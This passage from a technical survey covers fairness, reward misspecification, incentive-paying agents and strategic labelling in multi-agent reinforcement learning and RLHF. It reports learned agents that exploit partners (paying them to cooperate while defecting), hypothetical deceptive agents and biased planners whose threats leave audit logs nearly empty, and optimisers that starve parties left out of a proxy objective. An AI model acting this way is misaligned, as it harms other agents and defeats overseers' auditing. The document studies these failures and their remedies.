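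In the experiments, Fair-E spread the catches much more evenly, but the team's success dropped steeply once the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9 and the task became hard. Grupen and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of fixed roles, since herders and a catcher have to act differently and Fair-E pushes them to act alike.

A softer version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own policy but penalises differences between their headings. For two pursuers the penalty is

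1 − cos(heading of i − heading of j)

which is 0 if they head the same way, 1 if their headings are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the team's reward. Fairness cost little or nothing down to a speed of about 0.8. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the team held off a drop in success until about 0.7 by giving up a little fairness. Below 0.8, large values of λ reduced success quickly, and at λ = 1 the team did worse than with Fair-E. Someone therefore has to tune the weight for each task.

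They conclude that fairness reduces team performance less when agents are skilled enough for the task. That seems right for teams in which each agent must always play the same role. But if the pursuers are identical, designers could keep the three specialised policies and shuffle which agent runs which one before each episode. The success rate would not change, and each agent would make a third of the catches over time.

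The same method works on X. If the agents take turns getting no apples, each averages 6.67 apples per episode, more than the 6 it would get in Y. This helps only if the designer is free to move policies between agents and an agent can make up for a bad episode later, so it doesn't help an agent that needs some apples in every episode.

### What happens to an agent the reward leaves out

In these experiments, the group's reward included every agent. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an objective omits something its designer values.

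In this model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. The designer's utility increases with every attribute, and the proxy increases with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine keeps changing the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as it can get.

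The first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute is still above its minimum once the process has settled. The machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy mentions. That would raise the proxy, so the process had not settled.

The theorem can be applied to agents by treating each agent's return as an attribute. In an example about content recommendation, the paper caps the sum of the squared attributes. With the same kind of cap set at 108, Y is just possible, because 36 + 36 + 36 = 108, but X is not, because its squares add up to 200.

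| Objective | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of all three returns** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| **Sum without agent 3** | 7.35 | 7.35 | 0 | 14.7 |

Maximising the full sum now gives equal shares, because concentrating apples on fewer agents becomes increasingly wasteful. Leaving agent 3 out of the sum still drives that agent's share to zero, even though the group loses 3.3 apples overall. Taking agent 3's last apple gives the other two only about 0.07 apples between them, but that still increases the partial sum.

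This use of the theorem goes beyond the paper, in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one person's concerns and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. The proof applies here only if their assumptions still hold, and the most doubtful is that whatever is taken from agent 3 can always benefit someone else. If agent 3 does useful work and needs apples to keep doing it, starving it would eventually hurt the others, so the optimum would leave it enough to continue. Clean-up lacks that protection because a trained cleaner doesn't get hungry and will keep cleaning even if it gets no apples.

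A second theorem concerns how far the designer's utility can fall. Roughly, it applies when changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the designer's utility below any given level. The damage is limited if an agent can only lose its apples, because its reward can't fall below zero. With fines of 50, as in Clean-up, its reward can fall much lower.

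Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to stop the machine from changing anything the proxy doesn't mention. Starting from Y, agent 3 would then keep its 6 apples. They concede that this is hard when there are many unmentioned things and nobody knows what they are. The second is for a person to revise the proxy regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement only while some attributes matter more than others, and only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. It would help agent 3 only if the person revising the proxy cares about agent 3.

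An objective can also go badly wrong by rewarding more than the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy adds a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal. The policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate goal instead of going on to the real one. Similarly, under some of the inferred rewards for the apple tree, agents looked after the apples but hardly ate any.

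### A risk score that used cost to stand for need

The best-documented case from a deployed system involves patients instead of artificial agents. Many US health systems run programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and they use commercial risk scores to decide whom to offer a place. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

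The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted their medical costs for the following year. Race was not one of its inputs, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

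However, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system. Because the score followed spending, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

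To estimate the effect on places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

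The hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile for the programme, so they could have corrected some of this, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

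The cost figure is a prediction target, not a reinforcement-learning reward. The algorithm did not learn by trial and error and was not trained to raise or lower anyone's costs, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not describe it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* classes the problem as label bias, the use of a biased stand-in for what a model ought to predict. The score resembles the partial sum because it largely leaves out illness that the health system hasn't spent money on, and Black patients had more of that illness. The numbers come from one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, which limits how far they generalise.

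According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on a larger national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

On 25 October 2019, the day *Science* published the study, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*). They wrote that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not" (quoted in Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*).

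## How those who set or receive incentives can turn them to their own use

The hospital's risk score stayed the same while doctors and patients acted, but when an agent or a planner pays others during training, the reward keeps changing. Whoever sets the payments can adjust them to its own advantage, and the agents that receive them can change their behaviour to attract larger ones.

### Learning to pay others

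In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) had each agent learn both an ordinary policy and a function that rewards the other agents. The function takes in what the agent observes and what the others have just done, and gives each other agent a reward between zero and a fixed maximum. The method is called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO).

Ordinary trial and error is a poor way to learn this. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later, so the payer gets little feedback on whether the payment worked. LIO instead follows the payment through the recipient's next learning step:

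1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its own reward from the game plus whatever the others pay it.
2. Each agent adjusts its policy to earn more of that combined reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment function to raise its own reward from the game in the second episode.

In the last step, the payer multiplies the effect of its payments on the recipient's policy by the effect of that policy on its own return. Payer i maximises

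E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)] − α Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the payer's reward from the game at step t, pᵢⱼ(t) is its payment to agent j, γ is the discount factor and α sets how heavily payments count against the payer. The recipient's return is not in the formula, so a payer benefits the recipient only as far as this helps to change the recipient's behaviour.

The results were still good for the group. In a game called Escape Room, one agent has to pull a lever, which lowers its reward by 1, so that another can leave through a door and receive 10. Ordinary learners never learned to cooperate, while pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum total of 9. In a small version of Clean-up, one agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and gave the cleaner some reward in return. Their harvest approached that of agents trained centrally on their joint reward, though this result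 comes from only five runs.

Yang and colleagues also tested LIO in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate. But when the researchers paired a LIO agent with a plain learner that could not make payments, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. The pair's total was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection. The researchers acknowledge that how to stop an agent from using its payments to exploit others remains an open question.

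### A deal that gives one side nearly everything

The apple tree example shows why a payer might prefer this arrangement. Each agent gets 3 apples if both hold back and 1 if both strip the tree, while an agent that strips it alone gets 5.

Suppose A promises B 1.1 apples for holding back, then strips the tree. B gets nothing from the tree and 1.1 from A, slightly more than the 1 it would get by stripping the tree too. A keeps 5 − 1.1 = 3.9.

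Both agents do better than under mutual defection, so B has a reason to accept. But together they get 5 apples, one less than under mutual cooperation, and A takes 2.9 of the 3 apples that the deal adds. A has no reason to switch to mutual cooperation, which would give it only 3 apples.

In this example, A bears the full cost of its payment. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, payers often bore almost none of the cost during training. The cost weight α was zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.0001 in Clean-up, so a payment of 2 in Clean-up lowered the payer's objective by 0.0002 while adding 2 to the recipient's reward. The researchers kept α low because a high value drove payments to zero before either side had learned what the payments could achieve.

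### Work that continues after the pay stops

A recipient can also end up worse off than if it had never received incentives. Yang and colleagues ran a one-sided Escape Room in which only the first agent could leave and only the second could pull the lever. The second agent could get 0 by doing nothing, but it learned to pull the lever, and its average reward ended up below zero even with the incentives included.

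The researchers attribute this to how the second agent learned. Early incentives made it likely to pull the lever, and it explored less and less as training went on. Because it rarely tried staying put, it might not go back to that even when the incentives no longer made up for what it lost by pulling the lever.

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure for such cases:

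exploitation = max(0, G_alone − G_paid)

G_alone is the agent's return when all agents learn independently from the game's rewards. G_paid is its return, including payments, when agents can pay one another.

Chelărescu tested two LIO agents in an Escape Room where the door was worth 1.1 instead of 10. One agent took the reward at the door, while the other kept pulling the lever after the payments stopped. Independent learners stayed where they were and got 0, so the unpaid agent counted as exploited.

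The prize had to be lower for the measure to detect exploitation. With a prize of 10, independent learners both rush for the door and lose 1 each. An unpaid agent at the lever also loses 1, so the measure would show no exploitation even though the agent does the same work.

The measure also gives zero for the deal over the apple tree, because B gets 1.1 with the payment and 1 without it. Chelărescu calls a payment fair if it at least covers what the recipient gives up by cooperating, and A's offer meets that standard too. The measure can detect when a deal has left the recipient worse off, but it doesn't detect when a deal gives nearly all the gain to the payer.

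Agents that pay incentives can also lose from them. In Chelărescu's Clean-up experiment, the apple picker finished with −60 and the cleaner with +100, while independent learners got about +5 each. When the picker tried to reduce its payments, the cleaner stopped cooperating. The thesis kept the default LIO settings, which give the cost of payments very little weight in training. This may partly explain the picker's loss, since an agent trained this way can easily pay out more than it earns.

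None of these agents needed to plan the exploitation, but *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review, considers agents that hide their intentions or persuade others to adopt a strategy that harms those others. In Harvest, an agent with unlimited rewards to give could reward the others for exploring very little and keep most of the apples for itself. This risk is hypothetical, since the review contains no experiments. One defence would be to let agents reject rewards from givers with a poor reputation. Another would be to punish agents that gain an unfair advantage, but the punisher would first have to tell deception from honest success.

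### A planner that puts some agents first

A central planner has no apples of its own to gain, but its objective still determines whom it helps. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, introduced an early version of the planner that rewards or penalises players to increase the sum of their rewards. Like LIO, it looks one learning step ahead. It changes its parameters in proportion to

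Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

V is the players' total expected earnings from the game, Vᵢᵖ is what player i expects to receive from the planner, and ηᵢ is the size of player i's learning steps. ∇ₚ and ∇ᵢ measure the effect of small changes in the planner's and player i's parameters. The first factor describes how a change in the planner's rewards would redirect player i's learning, and the second describes how a change in player i's policy would affect V.

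In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 episodes was 98.7% with the planner and 0.004% without it. When the researchers switched the planner off and trained the players for another 4,000 episodes, cooperation fell to 0.48%. In this game, the players therefore depend on whoever controls the planner.

The derivation requires only that the planner affects V through the players' learning, so it also holds if V = wV₁ + V₂, with a weight w that favours player 1. Baumann and colleagues did not test unequal weights, but the effect in this game can be calculated by hand. When player 1 switches from defecting to cooperating, it loses 1 and player 2 gains 3, whatever player 2 does, so V changes by 3 − w.

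| Weight on player 1 | V if both cooperate | V if only player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 |

The planner still promotes mutual cooperation when the bias is modest, with a weight below 3. Above 3, the same rule steers player 2 towards cooperating and lets player 1 defect.

The planner might not need to reward player 2 for this. In the original experiment, it began by rewarding cooperation, but once cooperation was common, threatening a penalty for defecting took less than continuing to give rewards, and its rewards fell towards zero. If a biased planner did the same, player 2 would end up with 0 per round, less than the 1 it would get if there were no planner and both players defected. A log of the incentives actually given would be almost empty, so an auditor would have to examine what the planner would do if player 2 defected.

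Limiting the planner's budget doesn't solve this problem, because a planner that can only move rewards between players could still take from player 2 to give to player 1. Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner with this limit, and mutual cooperation still reached 91.4%. Chelărescu points out that the method assumes a benevolent planner, and sees an ethical problem if players cannot inspect the planner's models or refuse its rewards and penalties. Chelărescu also suggests that competition between planners could improve their models, but might encourage them to deceive the agents choosing between them.

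### Gaming the rule from the receiving end

Those who receive incentives can exploit them too. Suppose a planner learns a tax that takes nothing from the first 10 apples an agent harvests each season, 40% of the next 10 and 10% of anything above 20. An agent that harvests 20 apples in each of two seasons pays 4 + 4 = 8 apples in tax. If it harvests 10 in one season and 30 in the next, it pays 0 + 5 = 5 on the same total of 40.

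This invented tax favours agents that can choose when to harvest. Those that have to eat steadily pay more, and the planner has less to redistribute. Uneven harvests lower the tax because the rate falls above 20 apples. If rates only rose with income, uneven harvests would no longer help, though agents with naturally uneven harvests could then pay less by smoothing them out. Taxing average income over several seasons would remove both opportunities.

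People respond to incentive rules in similar ways. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the under-employed.

How much a receiver can gain by pretending depends partly on what it has to give up to keep up the pretence. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader that has to learn a follower's private type from noisy observations of its actions. The type can be pictured as the size of a need that both contribute to meeting. In one version of the game, if the leader knows that the need is 1, it contributes 0.2 and the follower contributes 0.4. The follower would prefer the leader to believe that the need is 5, because the leader would then contribute the full 1 and the follower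 nothing. To create that impression, the follower has to contribute more than it would like at first, in the hope of contributing less later.

The researchers give the follower a manipulation budget, C_T. It limits the expected sum of squared deviations from the follower's best short-term response over T rounds, multiplied by a constant. The leader's regret is the extra cost it bears because it does not know the follower's type. For the worst-case type, the lowest regret that any learning policy in their model can guarantee grows at the rate

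max{log T, min{C_T, T}}

Over 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9. Ignoring constant factors, a budget of 5 leaves the regret at around 9, a budget of 100 raises it to around 100, and a budget of 10,000 to around 10,000, a steady loss in every round. If the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the leader's average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Better learning cannot get around this limit, because if a leader can accurately tell two similar types apart, a follower of one type can gain by imitating the other. But manipulation does not always hurt the leader. Güçlü and colleagues construct a case in which the leader's learning rule is biased and a little manipulation moves its estimate closer to the truth. Their results assume a single, approximately rational follower, a fixed form of incentive rule, and a leader that announces in advance how it will learn.

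Araldo and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a regulator offers a person an incentive to choose a sustainable option, such as cycling instead of driving. People who are less inclined to cycle get larger incentives. Because the regulator infers each person's profile from past choices, a keen cyclist could pose as a driver to get a larger incentive only by driving more often than they want to.

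The paper proves that faking a profile does not pay in any round t for which

t < 1 + (2/I)(C/R)²

C is the smallest expected cost of faking in a round, R is the difference in expected benefit between the largest and smallest incentives, and I measures how differently people with the true and fake profiles choose. If C/R is 0.5 and I is 0.05, the guarantee that faking doesn't pay covers the first 10 rounds. Reducing I to 0.01 with C/R unchanged extends it to 50 rounds. Beyond the guaranteed rounds, faking may or may not pay.

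Araldo and colleagues' formulas weaken their conclusion that a regulator can benefit from having difficulty telling profiles apart, because a profile that resembles the true one is also easy to fake. For similar profiles, halving the difference in how often people choose the sustainable option roughly halves C and divides I by four. The two changes cancel out, so the guarantee lasts about as long as before.

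They also ran simulations based on travel choices in London, with incentives of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 for three profiles. Faking a profile left people worse off when the regulator inferred profiles from behaviour, but better off when the regulator believed what people declared. The printed inputs need checking because they give the cyclist profile the weakest preference for cycling of the three, which may be a misprint.

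The result applies poorly to artificial agents because it assumes that a manipulator picks one fake profile and keeps it. Araldo and colleagues justify this assumption by the limits of human planning and explicitly exclude strategies found by reinforcement learning. Güçlü and colleagues let the follower adapt its manipulation from round to round, which is closer to what a learning agent could do.

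Both papers analyse one receiver at a time. In a group that shares a fixed budget, an agent that fakes a greater need would also take rewards from the others, and neither analysis measures that loss.

### Refusal, reciprocal payments and contracts

The simplest way to protect recipients is to let them refuse incentives. Chelărescu gave the LIO agents an extra action for this. It stopped the exploitation in the modified Escape Room but also the cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start and got a reward of 0.

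That game was a harsh test because only a payment between 1 and 1.1 benefits both agents. Pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1, and the door gives a reward of 1.1. If the reward were 10, any payment between 1 and 10 would benefit both, and agents that could refuse might find an acceptable payment more easily. Chelărescu suggests that recipients should also learn to predict how accepting a payment will affect their later behaviour.

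Another option is to let both sides pay. In the apple-tree example, B could respond to A's offer of 1.1 by promising A 2.1 for holding back. Whatever B did, A would then do better by holding back. B could strip the tree, pay A the 2.1 and keep 5 − 2.1 = 2.9. A can do better by raising its own promise to 2.1, which makes holding back the better choice for B as well. The payments then cancel out, and each agent gets 3. Either agent could still gain by lowering its promise, but by less than 0.1, because the other would strip the tree if the promise fell below 2.

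This fits what Yang and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents that both gave rewards cooperated, but an agent that was the only one giving rewards took advantage of its partner. But their proof that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation leaves out what agents lose by giving rewards, and the apple-tree example assumes that agents keep their promises. Reciprocal rewards also don't help an agent that has nothing to offer.

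Formal contracts deal with broken promises. Before the game, the agents agree to transfer rewards between themselves depending on what they do, and the environment enforces the agreement. For example, a contract could require an agent to hand over all five apples if it strips the tree while the other holds back. Holding back is then the better choice for both, and the total rises to 6.

But A could add a clause that makes B hand over 1.9 apples whenever both hold back. B would keep 3 − 1.9 = 1.1 apples, still more than the 1 it can expect without a contract, so it has a reason to sign.

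| Arrangement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only A can pay | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Both can pay | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Contract written by A | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6 |

The contract recovers the apple that the one-sided payment wasted, but A gets it. B's share depends on who writes the contract and on what happens if B refuses to sign. A designer who wants a fairer result could set a minimum share for each agent or let B make a counter-offer.

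### Testing agents for exploitation

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides some of the tools for testing for exploitation. Its benchmark contains 20 games that mix cooperation and competition. It keeps each game's payoffs separate from the reward used in training, so researchers can train the same agents on private, cooperative or mixed rewards and compare each agent's payoffs. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on every game under all three kinds of reward, with seven random seeds, and released data from an audit of the agents' behaviour.

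The benchmark also includes 101 partners, each with a fixed level of cooperation. An auditor could pair a trained agent with a generous partner and see whether the agent reduces its own contribution. But a fixed partner never learns, so this test would miss an agent that gives others incentives until they learn to cooperate and then stops. To catch that, the auditor would need to use a partner that learns and keep measuring the partner's return after the incentives fall.

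## How false or unrepresentative feedback tilts the reward

Agents can influence one another's learning with payments, and people can influence it with the judgements they supply as training data. False judgements can bias the learned reward, but honest ones can too if the labellers do not represent everyone the reward affects or if one reward has to serve people who disagree.

### How many people's choices become one reward

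Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train chatbots on people's judgements. Developers typically pool all labellers' comparisons, leave out who made each one, and fit a single reward using the probabilistic loss described earlier for ranked runs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks behaviours by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average probability that a behaviour beats an alternative.

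Suppose three labellers compare four harvest plans. Two rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. The third could instead falsely report B, C, D, A.

| Plan | Score with honest labels | Score with the false ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 89% | 67% |
| **B** | 78% | 78% |
| **C** | 33% | 44% |
| **D** | 0% | 11% |

An agent trained to maximise the reward now carries out B, the third labeller's favourite. The labeller lowered A's score by falsely ranking it below two plans that nobody wanted, which left B's score unchanged. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count allows this kind of manipulation, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it gives labellers an incentive to misreport their preferences.

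### Why an average invites exaggeration

Suppose three people each report what share of the apples should stay on the trees, and their ideal shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. If they all report honestly, the average is 0.37. If the third person reports 0.9 instead, the average rises to 0.5, that person's ideal, so averaging gives them an incentive to exaggerate. The median, or middle report, is 0.4 in both cases.

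The third person cannot bring the median closer to 0.5 by lying. Any report above 0.4 leaves the median where it is, and any report below 0.4 moves it further away. The person at 0.2 cannot gain by lying either, for the same reason, and the person at 0.4 already has their ideal result. So if each person prefers outcomes closer to their ideal, none can do better than by reporting honestly.

If the reports are averaged, the others may start to exaggerate too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three people could end up reporting 0, 0.2 and 1. None of them would then gain by changing their report. The average is 0.4, a reasonable compromise, but the reports no longer show what anyone wants.

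The median resists false reports because it doesn't depend on how far away the other reports are. If the third person really did want 0.9, the result would still be 0.4.

### What one strategic labeller can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study the same problem for learned rewards in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In their model, each of k labellers has a personal reward function, which is a weighted sum of known features of behaviour. Each labeller compares n fixed pairs and is more likely to choose the better option when the difference in reward is large. A strategic labeller answers as if they had different weights, to influence the trained policy. The designer wants the policy with the highest average utility across labellers. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can raise their own expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report.

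Two methods for learning from labellers with diverse preferences fail this test. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises the labellers' average utility, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximising the utility of whoever is worst off.

An apple harvest can illustrate the counterexample for the first method. A balanced plan scores 0.5 for harvest and 0.5 for apples left on the trees, while a greedy plan scores 0.75 and 0. Labeller 1 cares only about the harvest, and labeller 2 only about the apples left. Labeller 1 then pretends to dislike leaving apples as much as they like harvesting them.

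| | Labeller 1's true utility | Labeller 1's claimed utility | Labeller 2's utility | Honest total | Total with the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced plan** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Greedy plan** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lie switches the choice to the greedy plan, which raises labeller 1's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves labeller 2 with nothing.

A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, because a rule that protects the worst-off gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are. If labeller 2 gives half weight to each feature, the balanced plan is worth 0.5 to both labellers and the greedy plan is worth only 0.375 to labeller 2, so honest labels lead to the balanced plan. If labeller 1 claims that the balanced plan is worth 0, the greedy plan has the higher minimum. Even if the policy can mix the two plans at random, the lie raises labeller 1's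 utility from 0.5 to about 0.64.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one labeller who lies can eliminate nearly all of the group's welfare under Pessimistic Social Welfare. In an example that fits their construction, ten labellers each put a weight of 0.1 on a feature that plan A supplies almost in full, so plan A's total utility is about 1. Plan B gives an eleventh labeller 0.01 and the others nothing, but it supplies a lot of a feature that nobody values. If the eleventh labeller claims to give that feature a weight of 1, the method chooses plan B. The lie raises the eleventh labeller's utility by 0.01 and cuts total utility from about 1 to 0.01.

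This worst case depends on the liar claiming a preference ten times as strong as each of the others'. Scaling everyone's weights to the same overall length would block that lie, but not labeller 1's lie about the greedy plan, which would still win by 0.53 to 0.5.

### The price of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can be reduced to 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their proof treats labellers as voters and behaviours as candidates, then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule with at least three possible winners is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship, where one voter always decides. If the rule can use chance, the only strategyproof options are lotteries over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed candidates.

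Suppose ten labellers each have a favourite plan worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise has a total utility of 9.9, while choosing a labeller at random and following their favourite plan gives a total of 1.

This result covers the worst case and does not measure how much welfare a strategyproof method loses in ordinary use. The one-number median avoids the problem by assuming that people always prefer results nearer their ideal, which rules out many of the preferences that make voting manipulable. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a similar restriction that would let a median work for learned rewards.

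### A median of learned preferences

Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate a separate set of reward weights for each labeller.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Choose the policy with the best result under the least favourable of those medians.

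With d features, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. If everyone is honest, the policy's shortfall from the best possible average utility is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Additional labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 10 to 40 labellers halves the first term, but each labeller would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing.

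The protection against lying requires that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Each feature then becomes a separate vote, like the share of apples in the earlier example. This assumption would fail in the apple game, where a larger harvest usually leaves fewer apples on the trees. Each labeller's comparisons also have to cover any behaviour a policy might produce, including bad behaviour, because a lie can push training towards any of it.

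The proof that the policy approaches the best one relies on the median weight approaching the average as more labellers join. This happens if preferences are spread evenly around their average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so the best policy maximises the feature. The median is −0.1, so the method minimises it, however many labellers take part. Using the median to guard against one liar can therefore override the strong, honest preferences of a large minority.

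### When a label is only a vote

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule as labelling becomes deterministic, meaning that labellers always choose the option they prefer. This seems at first to contradict the work described above.

They assume, like Kleine Buening and colleagues, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the model has the same effect on everyone's welfare as a procedure that picks a labeller at random for each question and answers as that person would. If labels are deterministic, a labeller controls only which answer they vote for, and voting for the worse answer only makes the model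 more likely to give it.

When labels are noisy, how often someone picks an answer also reflects how strongly they prefer it. In the standard model of choice, a labeller who values one answer 1 unit more than another picks it 73% of the time. If they acted as if the gap were 3 units, they would pick it 95% of the time. With ten equally weighted labellers, that raises the answer's share of the pooled labels by about 2.2 percentage points, and the trained model shifts towards it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of exaggeration always benefits the labeller, and that the benefit grows with the exaggeration. A labeller who already picks their preferred answer every time cannot exaggerate further.

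The results are compatible because Kleine Buening and colleagues study noisy labels, which leave room for exaggeration. The two papers also use the learned preferences differently. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise look for the single best policy, while the other paper's model gives each answer roughly in proportion to its support.

That second difference is also why labeller 3 could manipulate the Borda count with deterministic labels. Falsely ranking C above A did not hurt labeller 3, because the agent carried out only the top plan. If the agent sometimes had to choose between A and C, and did so in proportion to the votes, the lie would sometimes give labeller 3 the worse plan.

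Making pooled RLHF strategyproof can also reduce welfare. If each labeller has the same weight on every question, the deterministic rule amounts to a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any such rule can lose almost all the attainable welfare in the worst case, which arises when a few people care a great deal and most people mildly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited in the four sets of human choices they analysed, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

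### How honest labels can drown out a minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 20. Showing it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it even though every user answered honestly.

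Even with more data, no method can reliably recover average utility if each comparison records only which option a person prefers, because the labels do not show how much the choice matters to that person. Asking people how much they care would supply this information, but it would also give them another chance to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

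Distributional preference learning estimates a range of possible scores for each behaviour instead of a single score. A wide range can alert designers to a disagreement that the pooled reward would hide, though the method does not settle whose preference should win. In a simulation where an unrecorded factor affected only some of the options, the method gave those options wide ranges.

To measure a minority's loss directly, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labellers with different preferences, varied the ratio between the groups, and trained a single reward model on the pooled labels. Accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with a group's choices. The last column is calculated from their figures.

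| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Overall accuracy if the test data had the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss had already happened at a ratio of 2 to 1, where the reward model agreed with the minority less than half the time. At 10 to 1, a developer who tested on data with the same mix of people would see about the same overall accuracy as with equal groups, and would find the minority's loss only by measuring each group separately.

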